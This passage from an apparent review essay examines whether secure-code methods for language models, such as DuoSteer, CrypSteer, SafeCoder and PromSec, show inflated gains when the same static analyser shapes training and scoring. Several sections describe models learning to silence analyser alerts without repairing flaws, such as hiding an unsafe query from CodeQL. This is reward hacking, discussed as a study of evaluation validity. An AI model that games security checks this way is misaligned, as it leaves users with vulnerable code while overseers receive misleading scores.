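Here z is a head's output and σ is its standard deviation, so a strength of 2 shifts the output by about two standard deviations.

Two of the example pairs in Yan and Yao's paper suggest how CodeQL's errors could enter the vectors. Both concern path traversal (CWE-22), in which an attacker makes a program read or write files outside the intended folder. In one pair, the "safe" program unpacks an archive and skips every entry that is not a regular file. This stops symbolic links, but an archive can also hold a regular file named `../../settings.py`, which Python versions before 3.14 will by default write outside the folder. In the other pair, the "vulnerable" program saves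 a review to a file named after a product number from the web address. The web framework, Flask, accepts only whole numbers there, so an attacker cannot insert a path.

Judging by the printed lines, CodeQL wrongly cleared the archive program and wrongly flagged the review program, though the complete programs may differ. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but both come from the CWE on which DuoSteer had little effect.

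### Results on 274 questions

The test consists of 274 Python questions from SecCodePLT, a separate security benchmark, with 70 for CWE-22 and 51 for each of the other four CWEs. The model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token. The table gives the percentage of answers that CodeQL flagged, including for two alternatives to steering that Yan and Yao tried.

| Weakness | Base model | DuoSteer | Fine-tuning | Prompt with hints |
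|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 32.9 | 30.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 3.9 | 70.6 | 15.7 |
| CWE-94, code injection | 51.0 | 37.2 | 47.1 | 25.5 |
| CWE-295, certificate validation | 5.9 | 7.8 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Average change, in points | | −26.1 | −4.6 | −25.0 |

Nearly all of DuoSteer's improvement comes from two weaknesses, CWE-502 and CWE-79. The number of flagged programs fell from 33 out of 51 to none for CWE-502, and from 28 to two for CWE-79. It fell only from 23 out of 70 to 21 for CWE-22, and rose from three to four for CWE-295.

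The paper's abstract gives the average reduction as 26.9 points, but the five changes in its main table average 26.1. Counting the 1.9-point rise on CWE-295 as a fall produces 26.9, so a sign error may explain the difference.

The zero for CWE-502 probably reflects a real improvement in security. In 71 per cent of the CWE-502 training pairs, the unflagged program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, typically in place of `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in stored data. A program that no longer loads untrusted data with `pickle` has lost that flaw, regardless of which analyser checks it. The model also kept writing working code, and the share of programs that passed the benchmark's unit tests rose from 62.7 to 88.2 per cent.

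Still, Yan and Yao are reporting a "detectable-vulnerability rate", which here means that CodeQL raised no alert for CWE-502 in 51 programs. One of them checked by hand whether GPT-4.1 had correctly judged the correctness of 500 outputs. They report no similar check of CodeQL's security results, although the 51 programs are short enough to check quickly.

The size of the effect also depends on the sampling method and the model. When the model picked its tokens with some randomness, as coding assistants usually do, the flagged rate on CWE-79 still fell from 66.7 to 7.8 per cent, but the reduction on CWE-94 shrank from 13.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The researchers repeated the procedure on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, with new pairs sampled from that model. The flagged rate fell from 27.5 to 2.0 per cent on CWE-79 and from 35.3 to 11.8 per cent on CWE-502, and did not change on CWE-295.

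DuoSteer seems to work best where the unflagged programs share one kind of repair. Most pairs for CWE-502 swap one function for another, and the largest group for CWE-79 adds a check. For CWE-22 and CWE-295, GPT-4.1 could not identify a single main repair in about 60 per cent of the pairs. Averaging many unrelated edits gives no clear direction. This explanation is plausible, but five CWEs are too few to establish it.

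### Fine-tuning and prompting as a check

The same paper contains evidence against the simplest worry about shared analysers, that any model built from CodeQL-approved code will automatically score well with CodeQL. Yan and Yao fine-tuned Llama on 5,000 working programs that CodeQL had not flagged, 1,000 for each CWE. The number of flagged test programs rose from 28 to 36 on CWE-79 and from 3 to 10 on CWE-295. The flagged rate fell for the other three weaknesses, but by less than five percentage points on average.

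Yan and Yao suggest that narrow fine-tuning can disrupt a model's behaviour more broadly, and that the five sets of training pairs differ in how well they teach a repair. This was a single 18-minute training run, so a better-tuned one might have done better. It still shows that exposure to CodeQL's labels doesn't guarantee a good CodeQL score.

Placing a list of pitfalls for each CWE in the prompt lowered the flagged rate by 25.0 points on average, almost as much as DuoSteer did. These hints used none of DuoSteer's labelled pairs, so a large drop in CodeQL alerts doesn't require a method built with CodeQL.

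DuoSteer's advantage over the hints is that its code works more often. The share of programs that GPT-4.1 judged correct fell by an average of 17.6 percentage points with hints and rose by 7.5 with DuoSteer. On CWE-502, only 15.7 per cent of the programs written with hints were judged correct.

None of this shows whether DuoSteer's vectors picked up CodeQL's errors. Finding that out takes a second opinion on the code.

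### Settings chosen on the test questions

Steering needs no training, but someone has to choose its settings. DuoSteer's settings are the number of heads (16, 32, 64 or 128) and two strengths (each 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10), which allow at least 100 combinations. For the results above, Yan and Yao tried settings on the test questions and reported the one with the highest joint score for each CWE. The joint score is the share of programs that were correct multiplied by the share that CodeQL did not flag.

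This can inflate the result in two ways. First, with 51 questions, a single program changes the score by about two points, so the best of many settings will usually have scored well partly by chance. Second, CodeQL supplies half of the joint score, so the selection favours settings that CodeQL rates well. Yan and Yao acknowledge this and say that the numbers show what the method can do, not how to deploy it.

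They also report a fairer version in an appendix. For each CWE, they chose the settings on 100 pairs that they had kept apart from the test, and then ran the test once with those settings. The joint score changed as follows, in points relative to the base model:

| Weakness | Settings chosen on test questions | Settings chosen on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | −5.9 | −6.9 |
| CWE-79 | +38.4 | +35.2 |
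| CWE-94 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| CWE-295 | +17.2 | +11.0 |
| CWE-502 | +73.3 | +73.3 |

DuoSteer's average gain drops from 25.5 to 22.7 points, so choosing settings on the test questions accounts for only a small part of it, although it accounts for most of the gain on CWE-94.

The fairer version addresses luck but still relies on the analyser, because CodeQL had labelled the held-out pairs too. The appendix gives only the joint score for this version, so a reader cannot tell how the flagged rate changed on CWE-295, where the swept settings raised the joint score entirely through correctness.

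### SCS-Code: examples from a separate dataset

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security in Germany did not use an analyser to define the steering vector in SCS-Code, which they describe in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They defined it with examples from a public synthetic dataset, in which each vulnerable snippet has a corrected version and a description of the flaw. They found 50 Python pairs were enough, because further pairs barely changed the vector.

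The researchers also record the activations differently. They put both snippets in one prompt, marked (A) and (B), with a request to choose one. They then append each answer in turn and subtract the activation for the insecure choice from the one for the secure choice. The secure snippet is (A) about half the time, so that the effect of the letter cancels out. In principle, the vector then represents choosing the secure code rather than the features of any particular program.

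They chose the layer where adding the vector most often changed the model's answer to these (A) or (B) questions. They fixed the strength at 1 for the main experiments and did little further tuning. CodeQL therefore did not affect the labels, the layer or the strength, which makes it a held-out analyser here.

They tested the models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs, and counted a program as insecure if either CodeQL or Sonar flagged it. Their main measure is secure-pass@1, the estimated chance that one generated program both passes its functional tests and counts as secure. It rose for all six models, by between 0.9 points (StarCoder2, from 45.5 to 46.4 per cent) and 7.5 points (DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 52.8 to 60.3). Subtracting the vector lowered the security ratio of four models by six to eight points, but had almost no effect on the two general-purpose Llama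 models.

In the paper's main results, steered Mistral scores 48.7 per cent, about level with the SafeCoder version of Mistral at 49.0. A comparison table lists steered Mistral at 42.2 per cent instead, but the figures in that row match those of unsteered CodeLlama in another table, so this looks like a copying mistake.

The researchers also tested four of the models on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program and checks what it does instead of scanning its source. Secure-pass@1 rose from 13.6 to 16.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.8 to 20.1 for DeepSeek-Coder, and from 17.0 to 18.9 for Mistral. CodeLlama's rise from 19.0 to 20.1 is within the margin of error. These gains are modest, but they are better evidence that steering can improve security than DuoSteer's much larger numbers, because neither building the vector nor judging the code involved a static analyser.

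DuoSteer and SCS-Code differ in too many other ways for the gap between DuoSteer's 26 points and these few points to measure the size of the shared-analyser effect. DuoSteer builds a vector for each CWE from thousands of the model's own answers and tunes each one, whereas SCS-Code uses a single vector for every weakness and language. A vector aimed at one flaw should work better on that flaw even with perfect labels.

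### CrypSteer: shared rules without CodeQL

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem, the misuse of cryptographic functions. They took ten kinds of misuse, such as fixed encryption keys, short RSA keys and broken hash functions, from earlier research on Java code written by language models. Five GPT models wrote 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Another GPT model then rewrote each one into secure and insecure versions that differ only in the relevant choice, for example SHA-256 versus SHA-1. With four variants of code structure, this gave 48,000 pairs.

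CrypSteer computes one vector per model for all ten misuses and all four languages. Simple averaging would let some repairs dominate, because the average difference in activations was 14 to 22 times longer for some combinations of misuse and language than for others. Lu and colleagues therefore scale every difference to the same length, then look for a single direction shared by as many of the ten misuses as possible.

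CrypSteer does not use CodeQL. Lu and colleagues wrote their own checking programs to score the output, and these apply a fixed rule to each misuse. The rules come from the same policies that defined the secure and insecure versions in the pairs, so CrypSteer is another case of shared rules, though the rules themselves are different.

A CodeQL score treats a program with no alerts as secure, whereas the CrypSteer checker has to recognise a secure use of the function before it labels a program secure. If it cannot classify the use, or finds both secure and insecure uses, the program doesn't count as secure. Steering a model into writing code that the checker cannot follow would therefore lower the score.

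The checker can still be too lenient. The training pairs for encryption modes contrast ECB with CBC, and the scoring rule accepts CBC. Neither covers protection against tampering, which CBC alone does not provide. The secure training examples use 100,000 iterations to derive keys from passwords, but a generated program needs only 1,000 to pass.

The first author reviewed 600 outputs without seeing the checker's labels and agreed with the checker on security in 97.3 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the checker applies its policy correctly, but it doesn't show whether the policy covers what matters, because the reviewer followed the same policy.

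Each model answered each of the 200 prompts 30 times. The table shows the percentage of all answers that the checker labelled secure. Every vector was applied at the same layer and strength.

| Model | No steering | CrypSteer | CrypSteer without pairs for the tested misuse | SCS-Code's extraction | Surgical Repair's extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 66.6 |
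| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 | 56.7 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 |

CrypSteer improved all five models by 5 to 15 points. The gains fell to between 2 and 10 points when a program also had to compile and contain the required cryptographic steps. Lu and colleagues did not run the programs to check that they worked.

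The middle column is the most informative for shared analysers. For each misuse, Lu and colleagues recomputed the vector without that misuse's pairs, then tested it on prompts for that misuse. A vector computed without hash-function pairs cannot reflect the quirks of the analyser's rule for hash functions. Between 73 and 95 per cent of the gain remained. SafeCoder, by contrast, made little difference to most models on weaknesses outside its training data, although cryptographic misuses resemble each other more than SafeCoder's CWEs do.

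CrypSteer's shared vector usually did better than vectors fitted to a single misuse in a single language. If steering worked mainly by matching the scoring rule, the specific vectors should have done best. For predictable random numbers, they made all five models less secure, while CrypSteer made all five more secure.

These tests have two limitations. Lu and colleagues chose the layer and scale of the intervention using all the pairs, including those for the misuse being tested. All ten rules also come from one policy, so the vector may encode that policy's general standard of good cryptography. That would be less of a problem than encoding a blind spot, since most of the policy is sound advice.

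### Other sources for the vector

The last two columns of the table separate the choice of examples from the method of extracting a vector from them. For SCS-Code, Lu and colleagues kept the (A) or (B) question but filled it with their own cryptographic pairs. Llama's share of secure answers rose by 13 points, while the original SCS-Code vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's security ratio on CodeGuard+ by only 1.3 points. Examples that match the test seem to matter a great deal, but the tasks and the steering strength also changed, and the same method added almost nothing for DeepSeek-Coder.

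As Lu and colleagues describe it, Surgical Repair, by Sandoval, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2026), compares the activations for paired instructions, one asking for a secure implementation and the other for an insecure one. It needs no example programs, so no analyser has to label code and an analyser's errors cannot enter the vector by that route. Lu and colleagues' adaptation, which used 144 pairs of instructions about cryptography, raised the share of secure answers by 0.2 to 4.9 points. The method might do better with its own choice of layer and strength, which they replaced with common settings to make the comparison even.

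Two further methods use the labels in other forms. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu et al., 2025) constructs its directions from pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, as DuoSteer does. THEA (El Husseini et al., 2026) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and looks for the features related to vulnerabilities. A feature can exist in the model without any labels, but deciding whether it is related to vulnerabilities still requires judging which programs are vulnerable.

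## When does a shared analyser inflate the measured improvement?

SVEN, SafeCoder and DuoSteer all reduced the number of CodeQL alerts. How closely that reduction matches the real improvement in security depends on how many flaws CodeQL misses, and above all on whether training changes that number.

### From flaws to alerts

Suppose that a share v of a model's programs is truly vulnerable. The analyser flags a share r of these, which is its recall, and wrongly flags a share f of the safe programs. The share of all programs that it flags is then:

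```text
flagged rate = r · v + f · (1 − v)
```

With v = 40 per cent, r = 50 per cent and f = 10 per cent, the analyser flags 20 vulnerable and 6 secure programs in every hundred. The measured security is 74 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the programs are secure.

Without false positives (f = 0), the flagged rate is r · v. Any recall below 100 per cent then makes vulnerable code look more secure than it is, and the error can be large. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared Bandit and the pattern-matching analyser Semgrep with security tests that run the code. Of the working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for 140 Python tasks, 62 per cent failed a security test, but the analysers flagged only 3.5 per cent.

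*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysers overestimate the security of code from SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec by 7 to 21 times. This figure doesn't show how much of each method's improvement over the base model is real, because the analyser overrates the base model's code too.

For the improvement, write r0 and v0 for the base model and r1 and v1 for the hardened one. Still without false positives:

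```text
measured relative reduction = 1 − (r1 · v1) / (r0 · v0)
true relative reduction     = 1 − v1 / v0
```

If recall stays the same after training, it cancels out and the measured reduction equals the true reduction, however low recall is. The measured reduction is too large only if recall falls.

The gain in percentage points behaves differently. With constant recall, the measured gain is r · (v0 − v1), which is smaller than the true gain. If recall is 50 per cent and the vulnerable share falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the flagged rate falls only from 20 to 10. When recall changes, the error is:

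```text
measured gain − true gain = (1 − r1) · v1 − (1 − r0) · v0
```

The right-hand side is the share of vulnerable programs that the analyser misses after training, minus the share it missed before. So the gain in points is inflated exactly when the hardened model writes more undetected vulnerable programs than the base model did.

### One hundred programs

Take 100 programs from a base model, 40 of them vulnerable. The analyser can see the flaws in 20 of these and misses the other 20. After training, 18 of the 20 alerts are gone. This could have happened in several ways:

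- In Case A, training repaired 18 visible flaws and left the invisible ones alone.
- In Case B, training repaired only 12 of the 18 flaws and rewrote the other six programs so that the analyser no longer detects the flaw.
- In Case C, training repaired all 18 and nine of the invisible flaws as well.

| | Base model | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
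| Vulnerable programs missed | 20 | 20 | 26 | 11 |
| Measured security | 80% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| True security | 60% | 78% | 72% | 87% |
| Recall | 50% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| True gain, in points | | 18 | 12 | 27 |
| True relative reduction in vulnerable programs | | 45% | 30% | 67.5% |

In each case, the analyser gives the same gain of 18 points and 90 per cent fewer flagged programs, so nobody can tell the cases apart by its alerts alone.

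In Case A the gain in points is correct, but the claimed 90 per cent reduction in vulnerabilities is twice the true reduction. Recall fell because training removed the flaws that the analyser detects and left the rest, not because the model learned to trick the analyser. For recall to stay at 50 per cent, training would have had to repair 18 flaws that the analyser misses along with the 18 that it detects. In Case B both figures are too high, and the gain in points is inflated by half. In Case C the measured gain is nine points too small, but the relative reduction is still too large.

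A relative reduction therefore needs more caution than a gain in percentage points. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report their main result as a relative reduction of 63 to 68 per cent. That figure holds for real vulnerabilities only if CodeQL's recall was the same before and after fine-tuning.

False positives can also distort the measured gain. If both r and f stay constant, the measured gain is only (r − f) times the true gain. But a model can learn to avoid safe code that the analyser wrongly flags. Suppose the analyser wrongly flagged six of the 60 safe programs before training and none afterwards. In Case A, the measured gain would then be 24 points instead of 18, with no additional security.

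### How training can lower recall

Training pairs chosen by an analyser, like those from SafeCoder's commit filter, leave out the flaws the analyser can't detect. A model trained only on such pairs will tend towards Case A.

The omitted flaws are probably not a random sample. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that static analysers are good at finding dangerous code that is present. But a missing check, such as a missing authorisation test, often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Wrong labels, like those for the pandas code, can do more damage than missing ones because they train the model to write vulnerable programs, which is a step towards Case B.

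A model can also learn the surface pattern that a rule checks instead of the security principle behind it. In `show_user`, sending the unsafe query through a library that CodeQL doesn't model silences the alert just as the real repair does. In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues say they suspect such shortcuts, and give as an example a function that SVEN generated. The function takes a login token from a variable called `headers` and loads it with Python's `cPickle`, which lets an attacker run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL did not.

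The example shows less than it seems to. Tessa and colleagues say the `try` block around the call interrupts CodeQL's taint tracking. The cause may also be that `headers` is a plain function parameter, which CodeQL does not treat as untrusted by default. In either case, people labelled SVEN's training data, so the model did not learn to write this code from CodeQL's labels. The base model may well have written the same function.

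Shortcuts should be more likely when the analyser's output is part of the training objective. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates programs and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward rises when a program passes tests and falls when Bandit reports findings, and Bandit also provides the main security score. Under a reward like this, a change that removes a Bandit finding without failing the tests raises the reward equally whether or not it fixes the flaw. SVEN instead trains the model to reproduce repairs that a person has accepted.

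Recall can fall even without training if researchers choose among candidates by the analyser's score. For example, three settings of a method might each leave 22 vulnerable programs in a hundred, of which the analyser detects two under the first setting, six under the second and ten under the third. All three are equally secure, but the researchers will pick the first, where recall is 9 per cent, over the others, where it is 27 and 45 per cent.

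### Circular analysis

Statisticians call this selection problem circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to measure it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall change after a treatment. When researchers split them by their activity before the treatment, the quiet neurons appear to fire faster afterwards and the busy ones more slowly. Similarly, if researchers keep only the prompts on which CodeQL flagged the base model's answer, even an unchanged model will look better on its next attempt, because it produced some of the flagged answers by chance.

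In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They took brain scans of people who were looking at pictures and making one of two judgements about them. Using all the scans, they selected the points in the brain that responded differently between conditions. They then split the scans into a training half and a test half, and used the selected points to predict what kind of picture a person had seen and which judgement they had made. Both predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

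When the researchers kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy in predicting the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy in predicting the picture type stayed at about 75 per cent. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect for picture type and produced a false one for the judgement. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42 per cent of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often be small.

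Their remedy is to measure the result on independent data. Yan and Yao did something similar by choosing DuoSteer's settings on held-out pairs, and the method lost only a few points. Independent data corrects for luck but not for the analyser's blind spots, so a study with a shared analyser needs both new programs and an independent way of judging them.

### Goodhart's law

The same problem is better known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to show that the demand for money in Britain followed a stable statistical pattern. The Bank used this finding to argue for abolishing direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates. Within a couple of years, its preferred measure of money, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits, no longer followed the pattern, though a narrower measure still did.

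Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar patterns failed in most developed countries at the time, and that the failure was almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. That led him to joke in a footnote that whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". He attributes much of the British failure to banks competing so hard for deposits that some customers could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

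For code models, the regularity is that flaws tend to trigger alerts, and recall measures how often they do. A held-out analyser corresponds to the narrow measure of money, which kept working while the official measure failed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms that fit the ways recall can fall:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its errors, as when researchers keep the setting with the fewest alerts.
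- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extreme. An analyser that finds half the flaws in ordinary code may find hardly any in code that already scores 98 per cent.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who alters the grades. Moving a query out of CodeQL's sight does this.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considered the models it tested too weak for this but expected that later ones might not be.

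None of the ways in which recall fell above requires a model that intends to deceive anyone.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the 100-program example, the weak form would mean that all 18 apparent repairs only hid the flaw, so true security stayed at 60 per cent. In the strong form, training would also have introduced new flaws that the analyser misses. Case B is milder than both, since true security still rises by 12 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Their proof concerns extreme optimisation, so it doesn't predict which form a particular secure-code method will show.

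### A comparison with an independent judge

Lunghi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of inflation, although they did not train any models. They ran Semgrep after each line that a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, they deleted the flagged code and passed the alert to the model, either as a comment in the code (a method they call Comment) or in the prompt (Steering). They also tested FDSP, in which the model repairs finished programs until an analyser finds nothing, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser.

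One of the test sets, RiskyPy, has 73 Python tasks on which analysers tend to raise alerts. Semgrep and Bandit checked the resulting programs for alerts, and GPT-5.1 separately judged whether each program had an exploitable flaw. Across three models, the four analyser-guided methods significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts in all 12 comparisons. By GPT-5.1's judgements, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two of the 12.

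The table shows the gains in percentage points for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the only model that clearly benefited. The judge's figures for Comment and the Semgrep version of FDSP are not statistically significant.

| Method | Analyser that guides it | Gain according to the analysers | Gain according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | none | 16.4 | 11.0 |
| Steering | Semgrep | 47.0 | 11.9 |
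| FDSP | Bandit | 43.8 | 13.7 |
| FDSP | Semgrep | 48.4 | 9.1 |
| Comment | Semgrep | 12.3 | −6.8 |

Steering and Self-Refine improved security by almost the same amount according to the judge's scores, but according to the analysers' scores, Steering's improvement was nearly three times as large as Self-Refine's. One would expect this gap if guidance by an analyser inflates that analyser's score.

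Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimising against an analyser can make vulnerabilities less visible without repairing them, but in their results the loss of false alarms inflated the measured improvement more. Before guidance, about 45 in every 100 tasks produced a false alarm, meaning a working program that the judge considered secure but an analyser flagged. With Steering, at most 25 did. At least 20 of the 35 excess points therefore came from fewer false alarms, and at most 15 from an increase in undetected vulnerable programs.

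Some alerts did disappear while the program remained insecure. Across all three test sets, Steering cleared an alert and left DeepSeek's program working in 92 cases, but 28 of those programs were still insecure. That proportion is close to the one in Case B, where six of 18 apparent repairs are false. It is an upper limit on the share of false repairs, though, because the 28 may include programs that were properly repaired but had an unrelated flaw.

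The judge is imperfect too. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66 per cent, and the judge agreed with each expert slightly more often. Random mistakes by the judge would make real gains look smaller, but they can't easily explain why Steering and Self-Refine scored about the same with the judge and far apart with the analysers. The study also used Semgrep and Bandit, whose rules are simpler than CodeQL's data-flow queries. A model that receives an alert while writing may also react differently from one trained on thousands of examples.

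### Secure habits that carry over

There is a good argument that a shared analyser can also make a method look worse than it is, because it can miss some of the improvement. A model that has learned to pass the visitor's name to the database as a separate argument may also do so when the name comes from the command line, which CodeQL does not treat as an untrusted source by default. It may also use the equivalent option in pandas, even if CodeQL has no rule for that library. CodeQL would miss the flaws in these cases because of the surrounding code, but the fix is the same as for the flaws it detects.

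Case C follows if half of the 20 invisible flaws are of this kind and training removes nine in ten of them, the same rate as for the visible flaws. The other half might be faulty logic or missing authorisation checks, which a habit of writing safe queries would not fix.

The results on unfamiliar weaknesses are mixed. CrypSteer kept most of its gain on cryptographic mistakes that Lu and colleagues had left out of its vector, but SafeCoder barely helped most models with CWEs outside its training data. Both tests are harder than they need to be for this argument, which only requires a model to apply a familiar repair in a new place, not to invent a new one.

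Lunghi and colleagues' results on the 140 tasks with security tests faintly suggest Case C. The analysers missed about 95 per cent of the insecure programs on these tasks. For DeepSeek, the analysers showed gains of 1.0 points from Steering and 0.2 from Comment, whereas the tests showed gains of 3.3 and 2.9. None of these differences is statistically significant, and for the smallest model, Steering lowered the test result by 2.9 points while the analysers showed a slight gain.

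The effects in Cases B and C can occur together. If training disguises six flaws and repairs nine others that the analyser cannot detect, 19 vulnerable programs remain. True security is then 81 per cent, a gain of 21 points. The measured gain of 18 points is slightly too small, even though a third of the apparent repairs are false.

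## What do other analysers and human reviewers find in the same code?

Finding out how much CodeQL misses in a hardened model's code requires judging the same programs by other means. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) did this for four methods and seven models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, the conference version of the 2025 study with the backup-script example. They ran three static analysers on the generated programs, tried two language models as judges, and read a small sample themselves.

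### Three analysers on the same programs

The four methods are SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+. PromSec revises a program until a scanner finds no more problems. CodeGuard+, which comes from the same work as the benchmark of that name, changes how the model picks tokens to favour secure sequences, without changing its weights. It also adds hints such as "use snprintf" to the prompt.

The models are CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B, StarCoder-1B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Most are small or old because Dai and colleagues wanted to match earlier work. Only PromSec works without access to a model's weights or token selection, so it is the only method they tried on the two OpenAI models. They did not try PromSec on StarCoder, which completes code but does not follow instructions. In total, they tested 21 combinations of method and model.

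Each model wrote Python functions for two sets of tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks. SecCodePLT+, the researchers' own extension of SecCodePLT with added unit tests, has 1,201 tasks, each labelled with a CWE. The analysers were CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, another open-source scanner.

CodeQL rated nearly every model close to 100 per cent secure on both sets, while Bearer and Bandit gave most models scores about 25 points lower. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, Dai and colleagues report scores of 98.8 per cent from CodeQL, 65.4 from Bearer and 74.8 from Bandit. CodeQL flagged 14 programs, Bearer 395 and Bandit 287.

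CodeQL's alerts covered only four types of weakness. Bearer reported risky or broken cryptography (CWE-327) 200 times. Bandit covered slightly more types than Bearer, but it missed weak hash functions (CWE-328) and password hashes that take too little computation (CWE-916), each of which CodeQL or Bearer caught. These counts don't show which analyser is right, since many of the 395 programs Bearer flagged could be false alarms.

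### Gains under different analysers

When analysers disagree about a hardened model, a difference in its score matters less than a difference in how much hardening improved it. On BigCodeBench, Bearer scored the plain Qwen2.5-Coder at around 65 per cent, and about the same with SVEN, SafeCoder or CodeGuard+. Bandit scored all four at around 75 per cent. CodeGuard+ showed no clear gain even though Dai and colleagues had chosen its hints by looking up what the scanners flagged in the base model's code, which they acknowledge is an advantage.

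This doesn't show that the published gains of SVEN and SafeCoder are an artefact of CodeQL. Dai and colleagues reproduced the CodeQL results on the original papers' test sets. BigCodeBench was not built around the weaknesses in either method's training data, and on other weaknesses SafeCoder made little difference to most models, even when measured with CodeQL. The simplest explanation is that the learned repairs rarely apply to BigCodeBench tasks.

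PromSec gives the clearest comparison because the 2025 version of the study lists its scores by analyser for both OpenAI models. The table shows how each score changed from the base model, in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, BigCodeBench | +0.1 | +8.8 | +9.2 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 0.0 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
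| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

On BigCodeBench, PromSec reduced the number of GPT-3.5-Turbo programs that Bearer flagged from 405 to 305, and the number that Bandit flagged from 280 to 175. CodeQL flagged only 11 before and 10 after, so anyone using CodeQL alone would have concluded that PromSec does nothing. An analyser that misses most flaws can therefore hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one. Part of this improvement probably came from PromSec deleting code, though, since fewer programs passed their tests afterwards.

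PromSec also offers a rough test of whether a shared analyser inflates scores, because its loop relies on a scanner such as Bandit. If Dai and colleagues ran it with Bandit, then Bandit is the shared analyser and Bearer is held out, so inflation should make Bandit's gains larger than Bearer's. In the table, Bandit's gain is slightly larger in two rows, equal in one and smaller in one, which mostly does not fit inflation. On SecCodePLT+, however, PromSec raised Bandit's scores for DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral but lowered Bearer's scores for both, which is consistent with inflation.

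Which methods appear to do harm also depends on the analyser. On BigCodeBench, Mistral scored lower with SVEN, SafeCoder or CodeGuard+ than without them when Bandit checked the code, but only CodeGuard+ lowered its score when Bearer did.

Across all combinations, an average of 4.1 per cent of the secure programs on BigCodeBench and 6.9 per cent on SecCodePLT+ became insecure after hardening. One task was to copy an Excel file and read the copy. Plain Qwen2.5-Coder did this with pandas. With CodeGuard+, its program inserted the two file names into a shell command and ran it with `os.system`, so a malicious file name could execute commands.

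The highest figure is for PromSec with DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT+, where 24.4 per cent of the programs that had been secure and working became insecure while still working. Judging by the other percentages in that row of the results, this is about ten programs out of 41. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and a second run of the base model would show how many.

### Reading the code by hand

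Dai and colleagues drew a random sample of the programs that Mistral with SVEN wrote for SecCodePLT+. At least two of them examined each vulnerability, and a third settled disagreements. The 2025 version gives the counts for each judge:

| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
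| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

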